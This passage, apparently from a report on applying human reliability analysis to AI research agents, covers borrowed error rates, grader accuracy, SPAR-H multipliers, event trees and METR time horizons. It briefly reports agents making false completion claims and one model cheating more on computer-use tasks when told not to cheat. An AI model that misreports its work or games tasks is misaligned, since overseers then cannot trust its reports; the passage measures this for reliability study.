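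The rate for copying numbers is the most relevant to the deception report. In one study, skilled machinists copied six-digit numbers from their own handwriting and made errors at a rate of 0.004. Swain and Guttmann attributed 0.001 of this to misreading and the other 0.003 to writing. They lowered the writing rate to 0.001 because the machinists had been concentrating on calculations. Adding the two rates gave them 0.002 for reading and recording a digital display of up to four digits. At that rate, a person who copied 40 numbers into each report would make about one error in every 12 or 13 reports.

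An analyst should not assume that an agent does as well. In the research papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers lacked proper support, which is more than 100 times the handbook's rate for copying. The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because they had to find each result among many files and describe it correctly, while the machinists copied numbers that were in front of them. But that difference is a good reason not to use the handbook's rate for agents, even though both tasks sound like copying numbers.

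The handbook gives no rate for errors of judgment because Swain and Guttmann had too few recorded cases to calculate one. They also pointed out that investigators of aircraft accidents had often blamed a pilot's judgment when the display was hard to read. SPAR-H, a later method, has a starting rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, ten times its rate for actions, according to Kelly and Boring. But the diagnosis rate describes trained operators working out what is wrong with a plant, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent will misread a request or overstate a conclusion.

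Swain and Guttmann made modest claims for their error rates, which they considered adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. They also tried to err on the side of pessimism.

### How well HRA predictions match real crews

Expert judgment can fill gaps in the data, but it is hard to validate. *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) compared two ways of getting error rates from experts. In one, the experts estimated the probabilities directly. In the other, they compared tasks in pairs, and analysts converted the comparisons into probabilities. The experts' judgments were consistent, and the different kinds of estimate agreed fairly well, but experts can also agree because they share a misconception. Nobody had counts of how often operators actually made these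 errors, so the study could not establish whether the estimates were accurate.

Simulators offer a better test. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which Kelly and Boring list as the Halden benchmark of 2006 to 2010, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how licensed crews would handle simulated accidents. The organizers then compared the predictions with the performance of fourteen crews in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. The teams' estimates of the error probability for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a later study with crews from a US plant, several teams applied the same method, to separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. These teams still disagreed, partly because they had analyzed the tasks differently.

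These studies could test analysts' predictions of which actions would be difficult and why, but they had too few crews to test whether a failure rate of 0.003 was correct. Even if all 14 crews complete an action, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.19 at 95% confidence.

Analysts disagree partly because some divide a task more finely than others. Those who split it into many small steps can get unrealistically low totals if they ignore the dependence between the steps. The same could happen with agents. Two analysts who study the same logs might reach different estimates because one treats "write the results section" as a single action and the other treats it as 40.

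Newer projects collect more data so that analysts can replace judgment with counts of observed errors. HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, and SACADA, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collect records of crews' performance in training simulators. SHEEP, from Idaho National Laboratory, uses simplified simulators that students can also operate, which makes it easier to run many trials. The NRC has also compiled error data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and published experiments.

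Expert judgment is still part of the field. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) presents a method intended partly to reduce differences between analysts, but the method takes its error probabilities from a panel of experts and assumes control-room crews that have trained to work together.

### Whether agents fit the handbook's assumptions

A borrowed error rate is useful only if the new workers resemble those it was measured on. Swain and Guttmann assumed that staff were trained and experienced, and defined a novice as someone with less than six months in the job. They estimated that novices make errors at most twice as often as experienced staff in the same conditions. A plant's workforce also changes gradually, so a rate measured one year will probably be about right the next.

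A developer can replace every copy of an agent's model at once, and may do so within months. Error rates can then change by much more than a factor of two, as the rate of false completion claims did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. So an analyst should record exactly which model produced each measured rate, and measure again when the model changes.

The handbook also assumes that an analyst can recognize which class a task belongs to. Reading a meter is much the same job at every plant, but an agent's task depends on its tools and the wording of the request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents five paraphrases of each task. Many agents were sensitive to the wording, although most coped well when the researchers deliberately made their tools fail. The researchers used only one software framework for each set of tasks and acknowledge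 that another could produce a very different pattern of reliability.

Analysts of human error face a milder version of this problem. At the plant in Bell and Swain's example, "verifying" that a valve is open means checking it and opening it if necessary. Bell and Swain advise analysts to ask whether all operators interpret such terms the same way. An analyst studying agents can run the same task with several wordings and more than one set of tools. If the error rate varies greatly, the task is too broad for a single rate.

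Measured error rates also depend on what the grader counts as an error. In an experiment that required people's two-digit readings to be exactly right, the error rate was 0.05, about twice the petty officers' rate under a more lenient rule. For agents, the grader may be a program with a faulty answer key. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose considerably.

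The effect of an imperfect grader is easy to calculate:

measured error rate = true error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true error rate) × share of correct work rejected

Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of its answers, and the grader catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of correct answers. The measured error rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Even a perfect agent would have a measured error rate of 5%. Before estimating a low rate, the analyst should therefore have people check a sample of both accepted and rejected answers. A second grader is also worth adding, because the judges of AI-written papers discussed earlier disagreed about whole submissions.

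### What an average error rate can hide

An average error rate may not describe any individual task. An agent that fails 10% of the time across 100 tasks (an illustrative figure) might have a one-in-ten chance of failing each task, or it might always fail the same ten and never fail the other 90.

The difference becomes clear on a second attempt, provided that somebody can recognize a correct answer. If every task has an independent 10% chance of failure each time, both attempts fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of tasks. If ten tasks always fail, the second attempt fails on the same ten, and 10% of tasks remain unsolved. For any mixture of tasks:

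share unsolved after two attempts = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate between tasks

The variance is zero when all tasks are equally likely to fail. It is 0.09 when one task in ten always fails and the rest never do, which accounts for the difference between 1% and 10%.

An operator who misreads a meter will often read it correctly the next time, so the first pattern approximates many slips reasonably well. The second pattern fits errors with a lasting cause. If an ambiguous request leads an agent to test the wrong prompts, a fresh copy given the same request may well make the same mistake. Confabulations that change from one attempt to the next are closer to the first pattern.

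Separating these patterns requires running each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = average over tasks of (2s − 1)²

Here s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. The score is 1 if every task always has the same outcome and 0 if the agent succeeds at each task half the time. Three illustrative agents, all with a 10% average failure rate, have the following scores when calculated from their true success rates:

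| Pattern of failure | Unsolved after two attempts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Every task fails one time in ten | 1% | 0.64 |
| Half the tasks fail one time in five, the rest never | 2% | 0.68 |
| One task in ten always fails, the rest never | 10% | 1.00 |

An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 for consistency, so a high score does not imply a low error rate. A consistent agent's failures are easier to locate, because it fails the same tasks each time it is tested. An inconsistent agent benefits more from another attempt at a failed task.

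Five runs per task give only a rough estimate. The first agent in the table would score about 0.71 on average in a five-run test, because small samples make outcomes look more uniform than they are. An analyst who overlooked this would conclude that 2.8% of tasks, instead of 1%, stay unsolved after two attempts.

### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Besides the 26 τ-bench tasks, they used GAIA, a collection of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They calculated twelve measures of reliability in four groups:

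- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out alike
- robustness to rewording, tool failures and changes of format
- predictability, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows

Outcomes were inconsistent for all the models, with agents often succeeding at a task in one run and failing it in another under the same conditions. The researchers had turned off random word selection where a model allowed it, so the variation in those models came from other sources, such as tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Repeated runs tended to use similar kinds of actions but in different orders.

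Over the two years of releases, accuracy improved much faster than the overall reliability score, which combines the first three groups. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Stronger models have appeared since, and neither set of tasks involves writing a research report, so the scores don't transfer to the deception example. They do show that an analyst can't infer consistency from accuracy.

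A high error rate would be easier to manage if an agent's reported confidence showed where it was likely to fail, because people could check those cases. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But on GAIA they had not clearly improved at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to those they got wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people choose which results to check.

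### Measuring an agent's rate directly

Since borrowed rates are so uncertain, the best base rate for an agent comes from counting its errors on similar work. A low rate takes many trials to establish. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

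If n trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 10% after 30 error-free trials, or 1% after 300. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4,700 trials.

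The trials also have to be independent, and errors in research reports often are not. Suppose a researcher checks 75 reports with 40 numbers each and finds no errors in the 3,000 numbers. If the errors would be unrelated, the upper bound is 0.1%. But if the usual cause is a misleading file name that affects a whole report, the researcher has in effect checked only 75 things, and the bound is 3/75, or 4%. Between these extremes, an approximate formula from survey statistics applies:

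effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between errors in the same group. With 40 numbers per report and a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative figure), 3,000 numbers carry about as much information as 610 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.5%. A researcher who has found no errors can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to base it on other reports or on judgment.

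Running the 26 τ-bench tasks 100 times each would give 2,600 results, which would measure the agent's failure rate on those tasks precisely but would be much weaker evidence about other tasks. Errors that the grader misses also raise the upper bound on the error rate. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, finding none in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 3 ÷ (0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%, instead of 0.1%.

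There may also be little time to collect the data. If a developer replaces the model every three months, a researcher who wants 3,000 trials on one version has to check about 33 a day and will finish just as that version goes out of use. Results from the older version can still serve as a starting estimate for the new one, but the analyst should widen the range to allow for the change.

In the deception example, the researcher might check 60 earlier reports by the same agent, with the same model and tools. Each report contains 40 numbers, and 48 of the 2,400 numbers are wrong, or 2% (all figures are illustrative). Two reports account for 40 of the errors, because the agent took half the numbers in each from the wrong folder. The other 58 reports contain 8 errors in 2,320 numbers, or about 0.3%.

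The average of 2% describes neither group, so the researcher should record two base rates. The first is the chance that the agent uses the wrong folder in a report, estimated at 2 in 60, or 3.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. The second is the chance that the agent gets a single number wrong while using the right folder, estimated at 0.3%. This estimate is more precise, with a range of about 0.15% to 0.7% if those errors are independent.

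The same 60 reports contain only 60 opportunities to misread a request. If the researcher finds no misreadings, the rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different requests, and for each one somebody would have to compare the agent's experiment with what the requester wanted.

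## Adjusting the rate for working conditions

A base rate describes a task under ordinary conditions. Operators make more errors when a procedure is confusing or an alarm panel is badly laid out, so analysts adjust the rate for conditions that raise or lower the probability of error, called performance shaping factors. An agent's rate may need adjusting too, because a rate measured on 60 tidy projects may not hold for a project with vague instructions and thousands of lines of log output.

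### How SPAR-H adjusts a rate

SPAR-H is a simplified successor to THERP that US regulators use. The analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis, which covers any interpreting or deciding, or action, such as pressing a button. The nominal rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight factors and multiplies the nominal rate by the value for each rating. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the values from the 2005 manual:

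| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate, certain failure | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; missing 50 | Designed to aid diagnosis 0.5 |
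| Ergonomics (displays, controls, software) | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit, certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

A factor in its normal state has a multiplier of 1. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises leaving a factor at 1 unless the analyst has enough information to judge it and it clearly affects performance. It also warns against double counting. For example, a complex action takes longer, so an analyst might mark down both complexity and available time for the same problem.

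Suppose a crew must diagnose a highly complex fault (5) with a poor procedure (5) under high stress (2). The combined multiplier is 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, and the error probability is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

Multiplying can produce impossible results. With missing procedures (50) and poor displays (10), the same calculation gives 0.01 × 500 = 5, and no probability can exceed 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction formula, in which N is the nominal rate and F the combined multiplier:

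HEP = N × F ÷ (N × (F − 1) + 1)

The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 99, or a probability of 50/149, which is about 0.34. The impossible probability of 5 becomes 0.83. For an action under the same three conditions, the correction only changes the probability from 0.05 to 0.048.

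The 2005 manual applies the correction whenever three or more factors are worse than normal, which gives a probability of 0.34 for the crew. Whaley and colleagues apply it only when the plain product would exceed 1, which leaves the probability at 0.5. Two analysts who agree on every rating can therefore report different probabilities.

Favorable ratings cause the opposite problem, because several multipliers below 1 can make an error look almost impossible. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for any single error probability. Below that level, events the analyst left out start to matter. For example, they note that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour.

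### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman trace most of SPAR-H's multipliers to THERP. The complexity multipliers come from THERP's error rates for responding to several alarms at once, which are 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. The multiplier of 2 for high stress is THERP's own value for skilled staff. The multiplier of 5 for poor procedures matches THERP less closely, since the nearest THERP entries differ by a factor of 3. The multiplier for missing procedures rose from 10 in 1995 to 50 in 2005, although another THERP table implies that working without procedures only doubles the error rate. THERP has no values for favorable conditions, so most multipliers below 1 come from expert judgment.

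The crew's multiplier of 50 therefore combines three separate comparisons, and nobody measured the three conditions together. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that real effects may not multiply and that the factors may influence one another.

Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, asked eight experts who had developed or studied HRA methods why the methods multiply. The experts generally called it a historical convention. Nearly all thought that the factors probably interact, although most methods treat them as independent. The few papers that had tested the question favored adding the effects. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, does this for 17 of its 20 factors:

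combined multiplier = 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …

Here each w is the multiplier for one factor. With the crew's values, the combined multiplier is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the error probability is 0.1 instead of 0.34 or 0.5. IDHEAS-ECA has its own weights and treats complexity separately, so this example only shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining factors. There is little data for choosing between the rules. Of the 27 tables in the NRC's collection of human error data, 20 cover individual factors and one covers combinations.

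### Which factors apply to an agent

SPAR-H's list of factors is a useful starting point for an agent, but an analyst shouldn't copy the multipliers. For each factor, the analyst needs to know what the agent's counterpart would be and what evidence would show that it matters.

| Factor | Closest counterpart in an agent | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Limits on tool calls, text or running time | Errors fall when the same tasks have a higher limit |
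| Stress | None evident | Errors change when only the stated stakes or urgency change |
| Complexity | The number of files, conditions and steps to keep track of | Errors rise as a researcher adds conditions to the same task |
| Experience and training | Training on similar tasks | The same model makes fewer errors after such training |
| Procedures | The request, the plan and any written instructions | Errors rise when a researcher removes or blurs an instruction |
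| Ergonomics | Tools, file names and error messages | Errors change when only the names or the tool output change |
| Fitness for duty | None evident for fatigue | Errors rise with time worked, even after a restart with an empty context |
| Work processes | Handovers between agents, or between agent and reviewer | Errors change when only the handover notes change |

If a warning about high stakes changed an agent's error rate, the analyst could treat the change as an effect of wording without assuming that the model feels stress. The analyst should also watch for double counting, since a vague request could count as both a poor procedure and added complexity.

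Agents can get worse during long tasks, but this differs from human fatigue because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, and a fresh copy starts with none of the earlier text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, a ledger of 400 easy records to process one at a time. One of the model's jobs was to flag records it had already seen, and its error rate at this was 9 to 12 times as high after step 200 as before.

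The model did not get worse at spotting recent repeats, whereas a tired clerk probably would. In one set of runs, it missed 7 of 120 recent repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterward. The additional errors were missed repeats of records from at least 150 steps earlier and new records wrongly flagged as old. This suggests that the growing amount of material caused the additional errors, although Serval's design cannot separate the effect of the text's length from that of the number of records in it. An analyst should therefore record how much text the agent has accumulated rather than how many hours it has worked.

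### Prompt wording and tool feedback

SPAR-H has no separate factor for the exact wording of a request, because trained operators usually understand a familiar order however a supervisor phrases it. The experiments with invented terms showed that language models do this less dependably.

Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by dividing an agent's accuracy on paraphrased requests by its accuracy on the originals. They capped this ratio at 1, so it doesn't show when paraphrasing raised accuracy. Models differed widely, and the newest ones were generally somewhat less sensitive.

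This ratio is also not an error multiplier, which depends on the starting accuracy:

error multiplier = (1 − ratio × original accuracy) ÷ (1 − original accuracy)

Suppose paraphrasing leaves an agent with 90% of its original accuracy (an illustrative figure). If the original accuracy was 80%, the error rate rises from 20% to 28%, a multiplier of 1.4. If it was 95%, the error rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, a multiplier of 2.9.

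Changes to the tools mattered less. Most models coped well with tool failures, and also when Rabanser and colleagues renamed tool settings, reordered data fields or changed date formats. An agent can detect a failure such as a timeout and try again, but it gets no cue to do so when a tool fails silently, for instance by returning an old file with no error message. The effect of silent failures therefore needs a separate test.

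### Instructions spread over several turns

In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues compared models that received complete instructions at once with models that received them in pieces over a conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports a performance loss of about 30% and attributes it to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. The simulated users in Laban's study never corrected a model's wrong guess. Rewriting the users' messages to make their meaning explicit recovered much of the loss.

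Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations more realistic. They took problems with known answers and turned each into a conversation in which a simulated user revealed details gradually, changed some of them and moved from one related task to another. By the last turn, the user had asked for exactly the original problem, so the original answer key still applied. Each conversation contained six such changes. These are the error rates for three of the nine models, with the error multiplier in brackets:

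| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1% → 19.5% (19.5) | 2% → 18% (9.0) | 3.5% → 21.5% (6.1) |
| Database queries | 20% → 29% (1.5) | 25% → 28% (1.1) | 24% → 47% (2.0) |
| Web search | 35% → 43% (1.2) | 49% → 60% (1.2) | 64% → 85% (1.3) |
| Software repair | 14% → 20% (1.4) | 14% → 16% (1.1) | 24% → 24% (1.0) |

Across nine models and four kinds of task, errors rose in 35 of the 36 combinations and stayed level in the other. The size of the increase varied far too much for a single multiplier to describe.

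On math, adding a constant to the error rate works better than multiplying it. The nine models' error rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, while the multipliers ranged from 5.9 to 19.5. The larger multipliers are also very uncertain, because GPT-5.5's original 1% error rate was only two wrong answers out of 200. But the constant doesn't apply to other tasks, since GPT-5.5's error rate rose by only 6 points on software repair. The similar rise across models could come partly from the conversations themselves, if GPT-5.1 distorted some of the problems when it generated the conversations' contents.

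Three other models, including GPT-5.1, failed every software task in the conversational version. Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching files. Running out of calls is close to SPAR-H's "inadequate time", for which the analyst sets the error probability to 1. DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200 calls, which may help explain why its error rate did not rise.

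Training can reduce the effect of giving instructions piecemeal. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open-weight models to respond to piecemeal instructions as they would to complete ones, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Multipliers, like base rates, therefore need to be measured again when the model changes.

If a researcher mentions halfway through a project that the tests should use held-out prompts, a research agent may continue with the old instructions. As a precaution, the researcher can restate the whole request after changing it.

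### Irrelevant text in the context

An agent's context, the text that the model reads before writing its next words, fills up with logs, search results and old drafts. Serval tested the effect of this clutter by inserting text before every record in the ledger. For each record, the model had to flag repeats, write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers.

| Text inserted before each record | Runs with a counting error | Error rate in copying and adding | Rate of first errors in flagging repeats, per step |
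|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.77% | 0.39% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| List of codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.57% | 0.19% |
| The rules of the task | 6 of 8 | 0.69% | 14% |

Irrelevant text made the model lose count in every run but had little or no effect on copying and adding. With the text, the error rate for copying and adding was 0.75 times the original rate (95% range 0.49 to 1.2), and on a second computer it was 0.96 times (0.59 to 1.6). The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without the text, so its true counting error rate was probably below 0.04% per step. With the text, the rate of first counting errors was 0.71%, at least 19 times as high if the steps are independent.

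A list of codes already seen helped the model flag repeats but made it lose count. Repeating the rules, as a careful researcher might, led the model to make an error in flagging repeats within 25 steps in all eight runs. An analyst would have trouble rating such text as a good or poor procedure, because the rating depends on which error is being considered.

Adding a short reminder of the correct count before each record did prevent counting errors. In a further test of 200 steps with irrelevant text, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and never lost count with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, and the model lost count in 19 runs. The reminder came from a program that had the correct count, so a real system would need a reliable source for it.

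Serval tested inserted text on only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier agent.

### Whether the effects multiply

SPAR-H assumes that each condition has a fixed multiplier and that multipliers combine by multiplication. The results for changing instructions and irrelevant text contradict the first assumption for agents, since the same condition can have very different effects on different tasks. The direction of the effect can also differ between tasks. With an instruction not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated less on programming tasks but more on computer-use tasks.

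The second assumption is largely untested for agents. None of these studies takes two different working conditions, such as vague instructions and a cluttered context, and tests each alone, both together and neither. Serval planned a condition that combined the rules with the list of codes but never ran it. Tack and colleagues combined several changes in one conversation, but all were changes to the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues tested paraphrases, tool faults and format changes separately. They also compared the effects on easy and hard tasks and found no consistent relationship between an agent's robustness and task difficulty.

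A proper test of whether the effects of working conditions multiply or add would need many trials. Suppose an agent's error rate is 2%, vague instructions raise it to 6%, and a cluttered context raises it to 4% (all figures are illustrative). The multipliers are 3 and 2. If they multiply, the error rate under both conditions is 12%. If the increases add, as in IDHEAS-ECA, it is 8%. Distinguishing 12% from 8% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 trials under the combined conditions, even if the other three rates are known exactly. An analyst with a particular project in mind would do better to reproduce its conditions and measure the error rate directly.

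### Clutter in the deception report

Suppose the agent in the deception example reads its 40 test results one after another, with pages of log output before each, and numbers the rows of its table itself. At the illustrative base rate of 0.3% for copying a number wrongly, a report would contain 0.12 wrong numbers on average. Serval's wider range for copying and adding, 0.59 to 1.6 times the original rate, would put the average between 0.07 and 0.19. A multiplier of 1, which leaves the average at 0.12, is reasonable here.

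Numbering the rows is more like Serval's counting task. In one set of 20 runs with irrelevant text, the model lost count within the first 40 records in four runs (20%, with a 95% range of 6% to 44%). If the agent uses row numbers to match results to test runs, a slip at row 17 could attach the last 24 results to the wrong test runs, even if it copies every value correctly. The analyst should list this as a separate error, because multiplying the copying error rate would not account for it.

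A frontier agent may lose count much less often, so the 20% is a reason to test the agent rather than an estimate of its error rate. The researcher could have it fill in the table 20 times from logs of similar length. Even if it never loses count in those trials, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. Having a program write the name of the test run beside each result would be safer, because the agent wouldn't need to count.

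## Combining error rates over a long task

Once each action has an error rate, the analyst has to combine the rates into one probability for the whole task. The result depends on how many actions the agent performs and on whether its errors occur independently or together.

### The event tree and the product rule

Human reliability analysts usually use an event tree to combine error rates. They list the task's actions in order, and the tree splits at each action into a success branch and a failure branch. The probability of each branch depends on what has already happened on that path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure gives the probability that the task fails.

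Suppose, in a small tree for the deception report, that the agent misreads the request 5% of the time, takes its numbers from the wrong folder 3.3% of the time, and otherwise miscopies each number 0.3% of the time (illustrative figures).

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the request | 0.05 | 5.0% |
| Reads the request correctly but uses the wrong folder | 0.95 × 0.033 | 3.1% |
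| Gets both right but miscopies at least one number | 0.95 × 0.967 × 0.113 | 10.4% |
| Makes none of these errors | 0.95 × 0.967 × 0.887 | 81.5% |

Before any review, the report has an 18.5% chance of containing at least one of these errors. The tree stops at the first failure because one error is enough to spoil the report.

The 0.113 in the third row comes from the product rule. If an agent performs n actions and each has an independent chance p of going wrong, then:

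chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

expected number of errors = n × p

For 40 numbers with an error rate of 0.003 each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.997^40, or about 11%, and the expected number of errors is 0.12.

Now suppose the agent fills the whole table from one file and picks the wrong file 0.3% of the time. All 40 numbers are then wrong, so the chance of at least one error is only 0.3%. The expected number of errors is still 0.003 × 40 = 0.12. Independent errors would affect about one report in nine, usually with a single wrong number, while picking the wrong file would make all 40 numbers wrong in about one report in 333.

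Applying the product rule to an average rate can therefore give a badly wrong estimate. In the 60 earlier reports that the researcher checked, 2% of the numbers were wrong, so the rule gives a 55% chance that a report contains at least one error (1 − 0.98^40). But 40 of the 48 errors came from two reports that used the wrong folder, so at most 10 of the 60 reports (17%) contained an error. Treating the folder and the copying as separate branches gives 14% (1 − 0.967 × 0.887), which fits the data much better.

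Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, apply the product rule to lists that language models write for engineers. If each item is correct 90% of the time, a ten-item list is fully correct only 35% of the time. They warn that the rule is a rough guide, because a model that misinterprets a constraint early tends to get every dependent item wrong. They suggest that such clustering can make a fully correct list less likely than the rule predicts. With the average error rate held fixed, though, clustering makes a fully correct list more likely, as the single wrong file shows.

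### A constant failure rate

An analyst often can't list the steps of a research project in advance, but can instead measure the project by how long it would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a widely used measure of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and tested how often AI agents completed the same ones. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs.

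Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, this is called a constant hazard rate. With h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of the task:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

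This applies the product rule to minutes instead of actions. An agent that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks succeeds 25% of the time at two hours and 6% at four. For a 99% success rate, a task can be only about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon, or 52 seconds for this agent.

The constant-rate model fitted the early data reasonably well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model then tested, METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference small given the noise. The human data fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

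Ord took the constant rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### A failure rate that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change over the course of a task:

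success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if the shape k is 1, falls if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted the revision in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one, but Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

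METR itself fits a logistic curve, in which β sets the steepness:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. In the last row, β is 0.83, which makes the logistic curve as steep at one hour as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Curve | Success at 2 hours | Success at 4 hours | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
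| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 27% | 9% | 33 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 36% | 24% | 14 seconds |

If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, assuming a constant rate makes its chance of success look too low on tasks longer than its horizon, such as a four-hour project, and too high on shorter ones, such as a one-minute job.

The last two rows nearly agree at two hours but differ by a factor of almost five at 99% success. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits to the real data, the 99% length under the Weibull curve was a twentieth of the length under the logistic curve. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve as more plausible a priori. The data do not show which curve to use for high reliability.

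Neither curve should be taken literally for very short tasks. With the human value of k = 0.37, a person with a one-hour horizon would achieve 99% success only on tasks lasting about 0.04 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Newer measurements

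Time horizons have grown so much that METR's original tasks can barely measure them, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the failure rate is constant, a 12-hour horizon implies a 63% chance of success on a project that would take a person eight hours, and the 95% range implies a chance between 35% and 92%.

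METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks help locate a strong model's 50% horizon, but they provide little information about 99% success, which depends on much shorter tasks.

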